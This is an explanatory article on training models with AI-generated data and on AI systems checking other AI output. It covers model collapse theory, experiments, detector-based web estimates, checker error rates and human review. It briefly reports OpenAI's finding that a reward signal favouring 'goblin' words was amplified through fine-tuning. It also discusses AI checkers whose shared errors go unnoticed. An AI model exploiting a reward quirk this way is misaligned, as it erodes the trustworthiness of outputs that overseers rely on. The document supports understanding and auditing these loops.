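# Training AI on AI Output and Using AI to Check AI: Effects on Error and Bias, and How to Keep Human Review Meaningful

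## What the training loop and the checking loop are

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now train many of their models partly on text, code and labels that other models produced, and they use AI systems to check a growing share of what AI systems write. In the training loop, one model's output becomes training material for the next. In the checking loop, one AI system judges another's output, and its verdict determines, for example, whether a document enters a training set or a finished report goes out. Both loops save a great deal of human labour, but they can also pass an error along unnoticed when the producer and the checker have the same fault.

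### How a language model learns

A language model is a program that continues text. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and for any stretch of text it gives a probability to each token that could come next. Training starts with a model whose parameters, its internal numbers, are random. A training program feeds it documents, compares the model's prediction at each position with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. The procedure treats the document's text as the right answer whether or not it is true.

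*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six models released with their training data and describes the usual stages of training. Pre-training, the process just described, uses most of the computing power and gives a model most of its knowledge. The largest of the six models was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Mid-training continues this process on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. Post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, for instance in a software sandbox or with a search engine. A program or another model scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. Developers usually combine this with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

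### Two routes back into training

Generated data, usually called synthetic data, is text, images, code or labels that a model produced and that developers use to train a model. They may generate it on purpose or collect it unknowingly from the web. Recursive training means training a model on data from an earlier version of itself, or from similar models, over several generations. It can lead to model collapse, a progressive loss of accuracy or variety.

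Developers already generate training data deliberately on a very large scale. Four of the K2 models share a pre-training corpus of 22 trillion tokens, and the team says about 10 trillion tokens of its data were generated. Ordinary web pages seldom show step-by-step reasoning, so the team had two existing models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, write out solutions to some 250 million mathematics problems. It also added ready-made public web collections, and about three quarters of the tokens it kept from those were model-generated rephrasings, translations, and questions and answers drawn from web documents.

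*It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several European universities, describes an extreme case of this practice, a corpus made entirely of generated text, most of it derived from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A model with 600 million parameters trained on this corpus beat two otherwise identical models by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests. One of the two was trained on Wikipedia itself and the other on educational PDF documents, and both had received extra training in how to answer such tests. Generated data can therefore help, but the PleIAs team also warns that when developers simply distil another model's answers, unverified errors can enter the training data.

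The unintended route is harder to measure, because nobody labels AI text on the web. Estimates depend on detectors, which are themselves models that use statistical patterns to tell machine prose from human prose. The Pew Research Center essay *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of Common Crawl. Common Crawl is a non-profit archive of the public web and a main source of training text. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs that AI had written or edited them. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, the share was 35%.

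Both figures are less certain than they look. Pew Research Center used a detector called Open Pangram, which gives each page a score between 0 and 1, and counted every page that scored 0.2 or higher. It chose that cut-off to match the vendor's commercial detector. The two detectors agreed on 96% of 62,370 pages, but this overstates how well they match, because most pages are human-written and easy to agree on. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.61. Open Pangram also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, when there was almost no AI-written text to find.

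The 35% figure covers at most about 1,500 pages, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code. Those pages are not a random sample of the web. Sites with paywalls or logins are probably underrepresented in both figures.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, used a different method and found about the same number, with roughly 35% of newly published websites in the Internet Archive AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but they also used a Pangram detector, so it cannot reveal an error that Pangram's detectors share. They found no significant rise in factual errors as AI text spread. However, the average similarity in meaning was 33% higher among pages the detector classed as AI text than among the rest.

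Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give a newer, much higher estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They put the share in August 2026 at about 24% of crawlable pages in all languages and 32.8% of English-only pages. Unlike Pew, they corrected for the pages that detectors miss and those they flag wrongly. They also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which explains much of the gap. They calculate that the same detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of all English pages, still more than Pew's 10%. Together, these estimates suggest that between a tenth and a third of English-language pages now contain AI text, depending on what counts as a page and how one treats the detector's errors. How much of it reaches a given model depends on the filters that developers apply afterwards.

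### Random error, systematic error and social bias

Whether faults in generated data matter depends largely on what kind they are. If an AI system that marks school essays out of ten gives the same essay a 6 on one run and an 8 on the next, that is random error, and averaging over many runs removes it. If the system instead adds a point to every essay longer than two pages, that is systematic error, which statisticians call bias. Averaging doesn't remove it because the error is in the same direction every time. Social bias is unequal treatment or portrayal of groups of people, such as giving the same essay a lower mark because the name at the top sounds foreign. An overall average can hide social bias completely if generous marks for one group offset harsh marks for another.

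*K2-Horizon* offers a good test of the distinction because the team left most of its generated data unverified. They did not compare the mathematics solutions with reference answers or run the generated code. The team argues that a model learns from every token in a document, so a solution that ends in a wrong answer still contains thousands of useful tokens of sound steps and notation. They regard the few bad tokens as ordinary noise, and argue that strict filtering would also discard good tokens and make the data less varied.

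This argument is reasonable for random error, because slips that differ from one document to the next do not teach the model anything consistent. But the same data shows how consistent a generator can be. When GPT-OSS-120B wrote programming exercises for the team, 73% of them ended with "Good luck!", often with a rocket emoji. The team noticed the phrase and deleted it, which is easy to do with a fixed string. If the generator had misunderstood some point of algebra as regularly, the mistake would have looked like any other line of working, and the argument about random error would not have applied.

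### Where AI checks AI

An AI checker is an AI system that judges another AI's output by scoring it, comparing it with another output or looking for errors. A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects generated data before training, so it may be an AI checker, a person or a plain program. Plain programs are the safest choice where they can do the job. For example, the K2 Team produced part of its data by asking a model for texts that followed strict formal rules, such as a word limit or a required keyword, and used short scripts to keep only the responses that obeyed every rule. Scripts cannot test most of the qualities that developers care about, so developers use AI checkers for those.

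AI models filter training data. The K2 Team ran three automatic classifiers over 7.75 billion web documents and graded each document by the highest of its three scores. This keeps good documents that one classifier underrates, but if one classifier overrates some kind of poor text, that text can get in even when the other two score it low. Such filters judge human and machine text alike because documents on the open web aren't labeled as one or the other.

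AI checkers also give rewards during training, a practice that grew out of a method in which people made the judgments. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a person compared pairs of short video clips of a simulated figure and chose the one that came closer to a backflip. The system used around 900 of these choices to work out a reward function, a formula for scoring any attempt, and then trained on its scores. The person judged only a small selection of attempts, and the learned function scored the rest. Developers now also use language models to supply the preferences or scores.

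Evaluation tests models and data on a fixed set of tasks. When an answer is free text, another model often grades it. The PleIAs team used an AI annotator, Propella-1, to grade its generated corpus against samples of web data, and the generated corpus scored much higher on educational value and signs of reasoning. The team concedes that the reasoning result is partly due to the explicit reasoning traces it had written into the corpus. Evaluation doesn't change a model directly, but people use the scores to choose models and datasets.

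Finally, AI checkers review finished work, such as a program before its release or a report before it goes to a client. A person often makes the final decision and risks automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's answer even when their own judgement or other evidence should have led them to correct it.

### Where the two loops join

The two loops merge when a checker's verdicts become training data. The K2 Team produced some of its mathematics data this way. Two copies of GPT-OSS-120B hold a tutoring dialogue, one as a student who sees only the problem and the other as a teacher who also has the reference answer. The teacher checks each attempt and either asks a probing question or, if the attempt is correct, ends the conversation. The team kept only the dialogues that the teacher had ended, 8.1 million of them, and used them in pre-training. The teacher's verdicts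 therefore determined both which dialogues were included and what they contained.

When the team set the teacher copy to use less reasoning effort, the average number of student attempts rose from between 1.4 and 1.9 to 3.3. The team has not checked whether the extra rounds came from student mistakes or from the teacher copy failing to recognise correct attempts. The second seems likelier because the student's setting stayed the same, though poorer hints could also have lengthened the dialogues. If the teacher copy did fail in this way, part of the training data consists of conversations in which it doubts a correct answer, and the next model learns from those as it does from the others. The reference answer at least gives the teacher copy something other than its own judgement to check attempts against. Without one, two copies of a model would tend to make mistakes on the same problems.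 Error correlation is the extent to which two judges do this more than chance would produce.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unintended case of the training loop. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that launch. ChatGPT then had an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". OpenAI found that in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward signal for this personality tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. The model therefore used the words more, and some of its answers went into the fine-tuning data, which made it even more likely to use them. Use of the words also rose in answers without the Nerdy setting, at nearly the same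 relative rate. GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause.

OpenAI does not say whether a model computed this reward. The evidence for the fine-tuning step is also weaker than for the rest, because a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many creature words but OpenAI reports no experiment that isolates their effect. The account is still a convincing explanation of how a small preference in a scoring signal can grow. A slight preference for confident wrong answers could grow in the same way, but it would be harder to spot than goblins because no odd word would reveal it.

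### A worked example: 10,000 answers

Two rates measure how well a checker works. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags. If a system produces 10,000 answers and 500 are wrong, a checker with a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 4% flags 400 of the wrong answers and 380 of the 9,500 correct ones.

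| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 380 | 780 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,120 | 9,220 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Only 400 of the 780 flags, or 51%, are right. The share is this low because the 4% false alarm rate applies to the correct answers, which outnumber the wrong ones nineteen to one. Of the 9,220 answers without a flag, 100 are wrong, so the checker has cut the error rate from 5% to about 1.1% among the answers it leaves unflagged. It has also flagged 380 good answers, which somebody must either discard or look at again.

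The rates are invented but plausible. At the cut-off that Visokay and colleagues used, Open Pangram caught 72% of AI-written English text on one standard benchmark. It flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language, so a checker's false alarm rate depends on the text it is checking.

How often a flag is right also depends on how common errors are. If only 100 of the 10,000 answers were wrong, the same checker would catch 80 of them and raise 396 false alarms, so about one flag in six would be right. As the producer improves, a smaller share of the checker's flags are right, even if the checker stays the same.

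If the 9,220 unflagged answers go into a training set, the 100 errors go with them. Because this checker missed them all, the errors may well have something in common, in which case the next model would be trained on a hundred examples of the same mistake. Random errors scattered over a hundred subjects would probably do little harm. Whoever runs the system doesn't have the table and sees only 780 flags and 9,220 answers that look fine. To find out that about 1.1% of the unflagged answers are wrong, they need an audit sample, which is a random selection of outputs, including ones the checker passed, for people to judge.

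## How errors grow when a model is retrained on its own output

The replace method is the simplest form of recursive training. A developer trains a model on human-made data, uses it to generate a dataset of the same size, and trains the next model on the generated data alone. The developer then trains each later model only on its predecessor's output. Developers rarely replace all of their data, and keeping the old data or adding fresh human data slows or prevents the buildup of errors. The replace method still shows most clearly where the errors come from, because nothing in it corrects them.

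### Three sources of error

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 sentences and exactly one of them mentions a certain rare disease. A model that had learned this dataset perfectly would mention the disease once in every 10,000 sentences on average. The probability that a new sample of 10,000 sentences from this model never mentions it is (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The next model would then train on data that never mentions the disease, and so would every model after it. Another sample might happen to mention the disease three times, and the next model would learn to mention it three times as often as the original dataset did. Each model learns the proportions in its own training sample, not the original ones, so it reproduces that sample's chance errors, and the next sample adds more.

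*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) calls this statistical approximation error. It arises because samples are finite, and it would vanish with an infinitely large sample. The paper treats it as the primary source of collapse and names two others.

Functional expressivity error comes from limited model capacity. If the data form two separate clusters and the model can only represent a single bell curve, the model will give a high probability to the empty space between them. The next dataset will then contain many cases that never occurred in the original, and a larger sample would not prevent this. Without other errors, this one arises only in the first generation, because the second model is trained on data from a single bell curve, which it can represent exactly.

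Functional approximation error arises when the training algorithm, or the objective it optimises, produces a worse model than the best one the architecture could represent. In practice, all three errors occur together. More capacity can reduce or increase error, because a flexible model can either smooth out the noise in a sample or reproduce it.

Shumailov and colleagues also divide model collapse into an early and a late phase. In early collapse, the model loses information about rare cases (the tails of the distribution). In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less.

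### Why rare cases disappear first

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how long a word survives when each generation simply copies the word frequencies of the sample before it. If the word occurs *c* times in the original data, the chance that it is still in use after *k* generations is at least 1 − exp(−*c*/*k*). They also give a more exact formula, which leads to these survival rates for words that make up a small share of the text:

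| Occurrences in the original data | After 1 generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |

A word is at risk of disappearing once the number of generations is comparable to the number of times the word originally occurred. The size of the dataset makes no difference if that count stays the same, so a disease mentioned once in a dataset of a trillion words is as likely to disappear as one mentioned once in a dataset of ten thousand. If the process ran forever, only one word would remain, and each word's chance of being the one left equals its original share of the text.

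Real language models do more than copy frequencies. They can sometimes infer a rare verb form from similar verbs, even if that form has dropped out of the data. They cannot do this for an isolated fact such as the date of a minor treaty, so the table probably fits isolated facts better than it fits grammar. Much of what a dataset contains about small groups of people is also rare, so losing rare cases is one way retraining could worsen social bias.

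### A bell curve refitted a hundred times

The arithmetic is easiest to follow for data that form a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. The mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean) describe the curve completely. Each generation draws *n* numbers from the current curve, estimates the mean and variance from them, and uses those estimates to define the next curve.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance, the value that makes the observed sample most probable, is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. The samples tend to lie closer to that mean than to the true mean, so the estimate is slightly too small. With *n* samples, it is on average (1 − 1/*n*) times the true variance. Each generation repeats this shrinkage, starting from the previous estimate, so after *t* generations the expected variance is (1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ times the original. With 100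 samples per generation, about 37% of the original variance is left after 100 generations.

This shrinkage is a systematic error, and the standard correction is to divide by *n* − 1 instead of *n*. The correction keeps the variance constant on average across many runs, but the curve still collapses in almost every run. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and a rise does not fully offset a fall of the same percentage, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall, for example, leaves 99% of the original variance. With 100 samples per generation, the median run loses almost two thirds of its variance after 100 generations, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average constant.

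*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) shows that the average over many runs can differ greatly from the typical run. In its version, the mean is known and each generation estimates only the variance. Over successive generations, the probability that the variance is below any chosen positive threshold approaches 1, so in a typical run it ends up close to zero. Yet its expected squared error, which is an average over all possible runs, grows without limit. A developer goes through the process once, so the typical run is the one to plan for.

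The mean also drifts. The mean of *n* samples differs from the true mean by chance, with an expected squared error of 1/*n* times the variance. Each generation adds a new error of this average size to the earlier ones. With the corrected variance estimate, the expected squared drift after *t* generations is therefore *t*/*n* times the original variance. After 100 generations of 100 samples each, the curve has typically moved by about its original standard deviation, the usual measure of its width.

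This process is slow when samples are large. Suresh and colleagues found that the number of generations before the curve collapses grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples per generation, so a million samples would delay collapse to around the millionth generation. Xu and colleagues found that the mean's drift stays bounded if the developer enlarges the generated dataset fast enough. Doubling the dataset each generation keeps the total squared error to twice that of a single fit to real data. When the estimates contain a substantial systematic error, the datasets must grow faster still.

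Sampling error alone therefore poses little threat to a developer with a huge dataset and a few generations of models. Experiments in which models deteriorate within ten generations must involve a stronger source of error, and a likely one is how people choose which outputs to keep.

### Choosing only the good-looking samples

Developers usually train on a selected sample of a model's output. They discard ugly images or set the generator to stay close to its most probable outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez et al., 2024) describes this selection with a number λ between 0 and 1. A λ of 1 means no selection, and lower values keep the output closer to the most typical examples.

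For the bell curve, the generator draws from a curve with λ times the proper variance, so the expected variance is multiplied by λ in every generation. At λ = 0.8, 11% of the original variance is left after ten generations, however large the samples are. With no selection and 100 samples per generation, sampling error alone would leave 90%.

Alemohammad and colleagues then tested the replace method on image models. They trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on 70,000 photographs of faces, reduced to 128 by 128 pixels, and trained each later generation from scratch on 70,000 images from its predecessor. They did the same with a diffusion model and 60,000 handwritten digits. They measured quality by precision, the share of generated images that closely resemble real ones, and variety by recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of the model's output.

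Without selection, both quality and variety fell. The faces developed a cross-hatched pattern, possibly a trace of the network's architecture, which grew stronger with every generation, much as the goblins did in OpenAI's models. By the tenth generation the digits were illegible. With selection, precision rose but recall fell even faster. At λ = 0.8 the digits still looked realistic in the tenth generation, but the model was producing practically the same image of each digit every time. Someone looking at those images one at a time would have found nothing wrong and would probably have preferred them to the unselected ones.

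Text generators have similar settings. A low temperature makes a model favour its most probable tokens, and other settings restrict it to a short list of candidates. These settings are popular because they improve each individual text. Xie and Hu (2026) point out in their survey, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, that they also remove rare cases from the generated text, which then becomes the next training set.

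### The language-model experiment of 2024

The experiment that made model collapse widely known used a very small language model, Meta's OPT-125m, which has 125 million parameters. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, cut into blocks of 64 tokens. For each block, the model generated the next 64 tokens, which produced a new dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on this dataset, and repeated the whole series five times with different random seeds.

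They scored the models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on the real text lowered it to 34. The later models, trained on generated text, did worse, and the paper gives the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This most plausibly means that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, since the model trained on real text scored 34. The later models were still far better than the one without fine-tuning, so they had learned part of the task from generated text. When the team kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance dropped only slightly.

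The decline is easier to see in the outputs. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled paragraph about architecture. The generation 5 model produced a long list of languages, and the generation 9 model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails. The team also used the original model to measure how probable its successors' text was. Later models produced more sequences to which the original model assigned a high probability, so their output became more conventional. They also made new errors, producing more sequences that the original model would almost never have generated.

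Repetition was an obvious possible cause, so the team penalised the models for repeating themselves. The models then performed worse, with perplexity doubling compared with the original experiment.

The result is real, but a developer cannot use it to predict how fast a large model would decline. The team generated text with beam search, which follows the five most probable continuations at each step and discards the others. This selects heavily for likely text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that selection from the effect of finite samples.

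Software can also speed up the decline. Text generators usually pick tokens using random numbers, and a starting value called a seed determines those numbers. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) examined vLLM, a program for running language models, and traced a rapid loss of varied wording to the use of the same seed for every request in every generation. The model then produced the same phrases each time, and training reinforced them. When Liu and Han changed the seed in every generation, or gave each request its own, the share of distinct four-word sequences stayed near 98% through the third generation.

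They suspect that the problem has affected published work. In data from one peer-reviewed study of model collapse, three quarters of the rows for one iteration repeated nearly as often as they would with a shared seed. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which does not normally use random numbers, so this fault is unlikely to explain their results. But some other reports of collapse within a few generations may reflect the shared seed more than the repeated retraining.

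### When facts fail and fluency survives

Readers can tell something is wrong when a model writes about jackrabbits instead of churches. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for a more dangerous failure, in which the text still reads well but the facts are wrong. They repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with one billion parameters, on data that was 25%, 50% or 100% AI-generated. After each round of fine-tuning, they asked it 100 questions in each of five subjects, such as geography and world religions.

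They describe three stages. At first the model keeps its knowledge. Then its accuracy falls, but it still answers confidently and in the right format. Finally it stops following instructions, and its answers are no better than chance. When trained only on generated data, the model reached the second stage within a few generations and later the third. With 25% generated data, it reached the second stage much later.

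One question concerned the Spanish conquest of the Americas. The model at first answered correctly that the Spanish wanted to expand their territories, and assigned this a probability of 99.9%. By generation 6 of the run with 25% generated data, it assigned a probability of 94% to the answer that they were escaping oppression at home, and added that "the text explicitly states" this.

In the run with only generated data, the model still predicted its own text well from generation 5 to generation 10, with stable perplexity, but its perplexity on human-written text rose steeply. A passage from generation 5 describes naval power in the Indian Ocean fluently but gives an important role to Port Royal, a name best known for a harbour in Jamaica. By generation 8, the text repeated "the neighboring kingdoms of the neighboring kingdoms" over and over.

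This is suggestive evidence from one small model. With 100 questions per subject, chance can easily move a score by five points. The paper's three example runs supposedly start from the same model, yet they do not all give the same first answer to the question about Spain. The timing also depends on the test. On questions about American history, the model collapsed by generation 6 when the prompt included worked examples, but stayed above chance until about generation 8 with a prompt for a short answer. The order of events is more believable than the exact generation numbers, because training rewards the model for imitating the form of its data whether or not the facts are true.

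### How errors carry over in diffusion models

Newer theory describes more precisely how errors accumulate in diffusion models, which generate many of today's images and videos. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. At each step, a neural network estimates the score, which describes how to change the noisy image to make it more probable.

In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) analyse a loop in which each generation trains on a mix of fresh real data (a share α) and its predecessor's output. They prove that, when the errors in the score are small, the gap between a model's training data and its output is proportional to the squared error, within constant factors. Earlier theory gave only an upper limit on this gap, so it was possible that the errors did no harm. The new lower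 limit rules that out unless the errors cancel as the image is generated, which the researchers consider very unlikely in practice.

Fresh data shrinks the inherited part of the gap by a factor of (1 − α)² in every generation, so an error from *m* generations ago has a weight of (1 − α)²ᵐ. With 10% fresh data, an error from ten generations ago still has 12% of its original weight, and with 50% it has about a millionth. The weight approaches 1 as α approaches zero, and with no fresh data, which is the replace method, old errors never fade. The theorem requires some fresh data and errors that shrink fast enough over time for their total to stay finite. If every generation adds at least some minimum error, the model never settles on the true distribution.

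*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026), by the same three researchers, shows where such a loop ends and that a model drifts even if it learns perfectly. Developers normally stop removing noise slightly early because the score becomes numerically unstable near the end. Each image therefore keeps a trace of noise, which the next generation learns as part of the data before adding its own.

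The loop converges to a mixture of ever noisier copies of the real data. With 10% fresh data, 10% of the final mixture has gone through this step once, 9% twice, and 35% more than ten times. Fine structure, such as tails and separate clusters, fades much faster than the mean and the overall spread. As the share of fresh data falls, the end point approaches pure noise. Model collapse therefore does not always make the output narrower, although it does shrink the bell curve to a single point.

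The team tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, over eight generations. The models moved towards the predicted end point, and did so faster when they had more fresh data. They also lost fine detail, most of all when they had little fresh data. The team attributes this loss to the neural network, which smooths images, because stopping early would add graininess instead. In a real system the two effects compete. The theory of the end point covers only the graininess, which developers could in theory remove by stopping a little later in every generation.

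### What an operator would see

An operator sees samples and test scores, but the average score falls only slightly when a model loses rare cases. If ten of a test's 1,000 questions concern rare cases, a model that used to get all ten right and now fails them all drops by one percentage point. The operator could easily mistake that drop for ordinary variation between training runs.

A fall in entropy gives an earlier warning. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible outputs, so it falls when the model concentrates on a few of them. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) reports that in an experiment with GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, entropy fell before perplexity on held-out text began to rise. Entropy also fell before the damage became visible in an image-classification test over 25 generations. Xie and Hu recommend tracking entropy along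 with the number of distinct word sequences, the probability of the most common tokens and the accuracy on rare names.

However, measures of variety can mislead. In Liu and Han's experiments without a repeated seed, five models drifted slowly, and three of them became incoherent while their diversity scores stayed high, since nonsense can be very varied. In a simulation that started with 25 separate clusters of points, Alemohammad and colleagues found that overall variance tracked the loss of clusters less well than recall did, because the distance between the surviving clusters can keep the variance high. An operator therefore needs to measure both variety and correctness.

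| What is happening | What would reveal it | What would show little or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Rare cases disappear | Tests made up of rare cases; recall against real data; often falling entropy | Average test scores; precision; reading a few samples |
| Facts fail while the text stays fluent | Answers checked against a reliable key; perplexity on human-written text | Fluency; correct format; the model's confidence; perplexity on its own text |
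| Output becomes repetitive or incoherent | Reading a few samples; perplexity on human-written text | Diversity scores, if the nonsense is varied; perplexity on its own text, for a while |

Automatic graders can also fail in the last stage. Keisha and colleagues used a model to estimate whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning. In the run with only generated data, this score rose again in the late generations because the long, garbled answers happened to share words with the correct ones.

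The test set has to come from outside the retraining loop. If an operator builds it from an earlier generation's output, it will lack the rare cases that generation had already lost, and a model that no longer produces those cases can still get a perfect score.

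## How much human-made data to keep, and how to combine it with generated data

A developer who mixes human and generated data has to decide whether to keep the data from earlier rounds, how much new human data to add, and how much weight to give each kind. A round means training one model and using it to generate data for the next. Keeping the old data is the cheapest protection and is enough to stop chance errors from growing without limit.

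### Replacing old data or keeping it

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the replace method with the accumulate method, in which the developer keeps all earlier data and adds each generated batch to it. The models collapsed when generated data replaced the old data, but not when it accumulated alongside the original human data. The team concluded that the danger "may not be as dire as had been portrayed".

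The arithmetic for the mean of a bell curve explains the difference. Under the replace method, chance errors add up, so the tenth model's expected squared error is ten times the first model's. Under the accumulate method with equal batches, the second batch is half of the pool when it is added and the third batch is one third, so their chance errors count for less. Because the error is squared, the second batch adds at most a quarter of the first model's expected squared error, the third at most a ninth, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the expected squared error never exceeds 1.65 times its starting value.

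Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, found the same contrast in three settings: fitting bell curves in several dimensions, estimating distributions by placing a small bump on every data point, and fine-tuning language models. The replace method led to collapse in all three, while the accumulate method kept the test loss stable even though the human share of the pool shrank towards zero.

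Accumulating data enlarges the training set every round, which raises the computing bill. Kazdan and colleagues also tested a version in which the developer keeps all the data but trains each model on a random subset of constant size. Performance then got worse slowly. The share of human data in the subset shrinks as generated data accumulates. If the pool holds one batch of 10,000 human documents and nine generated batches of the same size, a random subset of 10,000 contains about 1,000 human documents. If ten of the original human documents mentioned a fact, about one of them will be in the subset, and the model depends on generated text for any other mentions. A developer who knows which documents are human can avoid this by sampling them more often.

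Gerstgrasser and colleagues left several common practices for later work, including adding new human data each round and having people select among the outputs. They also always sampled outputs at random, so their result doesn't cover a developer who accumulates only the most typical outputs. That kind of selection quickly reduced variety in the image experiments.

### Adding fresh human data without labels

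A developer who crawls the web every year collects new human text and new AI text together, usually without knowing which is which. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, worked out when a model trained this way still approaches the true distribution. Their model is a bell curve in any number of dimensions. The data pool starts as a set of human samples. In each round, the developer adds a batch, part human and part drawn from the current curve, and refits the mean and the covariance (the variances, and how the dimensions vary together) to the whole pool.

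They proved that the estimates converge on the truth exactly when

Σ (1 − αₜ) · bₜ / Nₜ₊₁ = ∞

Here αₜ is the generated fraction of the batch added in round *t*, bₜ is the size of that batch, and Nₜ₊₁ is the size of the pool afterwards. Each term is the fraction of that pool that is fresh human data from round *t*.

When the quantity being estimated is a mean, generated samples centre on the current estimate, so on average they leave its error unchanged. Human samples centre on the true value and pull the estimate towards it. If fresh human data makes up 2% of the pool, the expected error shrinks by 2% in that round. Over many rounds, the expected error falls to zero only if the sum of these percentages grows without limit. Otherwise, part of the original error remains permanently.

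If all batches are the same size, the *t*-th batch makes up roughly 1/*t* of the pool when it is added. If 1% of every batch is human, the terms are about 0.01/*t*, and their sum grows very slowly but without limit. If the human fraction falls as 1/log *t*, the terms are 1/(*t* log *t*), and the sum is still infinite. If it falls as 1/*t*, the terms are 1/*t*², the sum is finite, and the estimate never reaches the true value.

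The 1/*t* case fails even though the total amount of human data grows without limit, because the generated data grows so much faster that each new human contribution barely changes the pool. Safety depends on the share of human documents in everything the model trains on, so a developer cannot judge it from the number collected.

The theorem covers only chance errors, because its model is a bell curve that can represent the true distribution exactly. It does not cover systematic errors, such as those of a neural network that smooths away the same feature of its data in every round.

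### How much the generated share slows learning

The speed of convergence matters to someone who will train only five models. Turgeman and Tirer also calculated this speed for batches of equal size, each with the same fraction α of generated data. If α is below one half, the expected squared error of the mean falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the size of the pool. Human data alone gives the same rate, but including generated data makes the error larger by a constant factor. If α is above one half, the error falls more slowly, in proportion to N^(−2(1−α)).

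If 90% of each batch is generated, the exponent is −0.2, so halving the error takes 2⁵, or 32, times as much data. It takes twice as much with purely human data and four times as much when 75% is generated. At 99%, it takes about 10¹⁵ times as much, which is impossible in practice.

The simulation began with 20 human samples and added ten samples per round. When 90% of the added samples were generated, the error rose by 25% before it began to fall. Once the pool held a million samples, about 100,000 of them human, the estimate was roughly as accurate as one from 100 human samples alone.

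The values below, calculated with the same formulas, compare the methods over a realistic number of rounds. Each value is the tenth model's expected squared error as a multiple of the first model's, for large batches of equal size.

| Method | Training on everything | Training on the human data alone |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | 10 | 1 |
| Accumulate, no new human data | 1.55 | 1 |
| Accumulate, 10% of each new batch human | 1.12 | 0.53 |
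| Accumulate, 50% of each new batch human | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Only human data | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With 10% fresh human data, the tenth model is still slightly worse than the first. The theorem guarantees that the models will eventually improve, but a developer could easily abandon the project before then.

Turgeman and Tirer found a similar pattern in a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They started with 5,000 photographs and enlarged the pool by 5,000 images in each of eight further rounds. They scored the models by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much a group of generated images differs from real ones, so lower is better. The first model scored 33.8.

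| Generated share of each new batch | Photographs in the final pool | Final FID, all images | FID with the photographs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45,000 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 25% | 35,000 | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| 75% | 15,000 | above 27 | 13.8 |
| 100% | 5,000 | 39.7 | 33.8 |

Deleting the generated images would have helped a little at 25% and a lot at 75%. The researchers ran each setting only once. At 75%, the score stopped improving partway, which the theory does not predict, and they suspect their simple training method was the cause.

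### Weighting the two kinds differently

A developer who can tell human-made data from generated data can weight them differently. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2026) derives the best weights. As a small example of what weighting can achieve, suppose each round brings 1,000 new human samples and 1,000 samples from the previous model, and the developer has thrown away everything older. The developer estimates the mean as *w* times the human average plus (1 − *w*) times the generated average.

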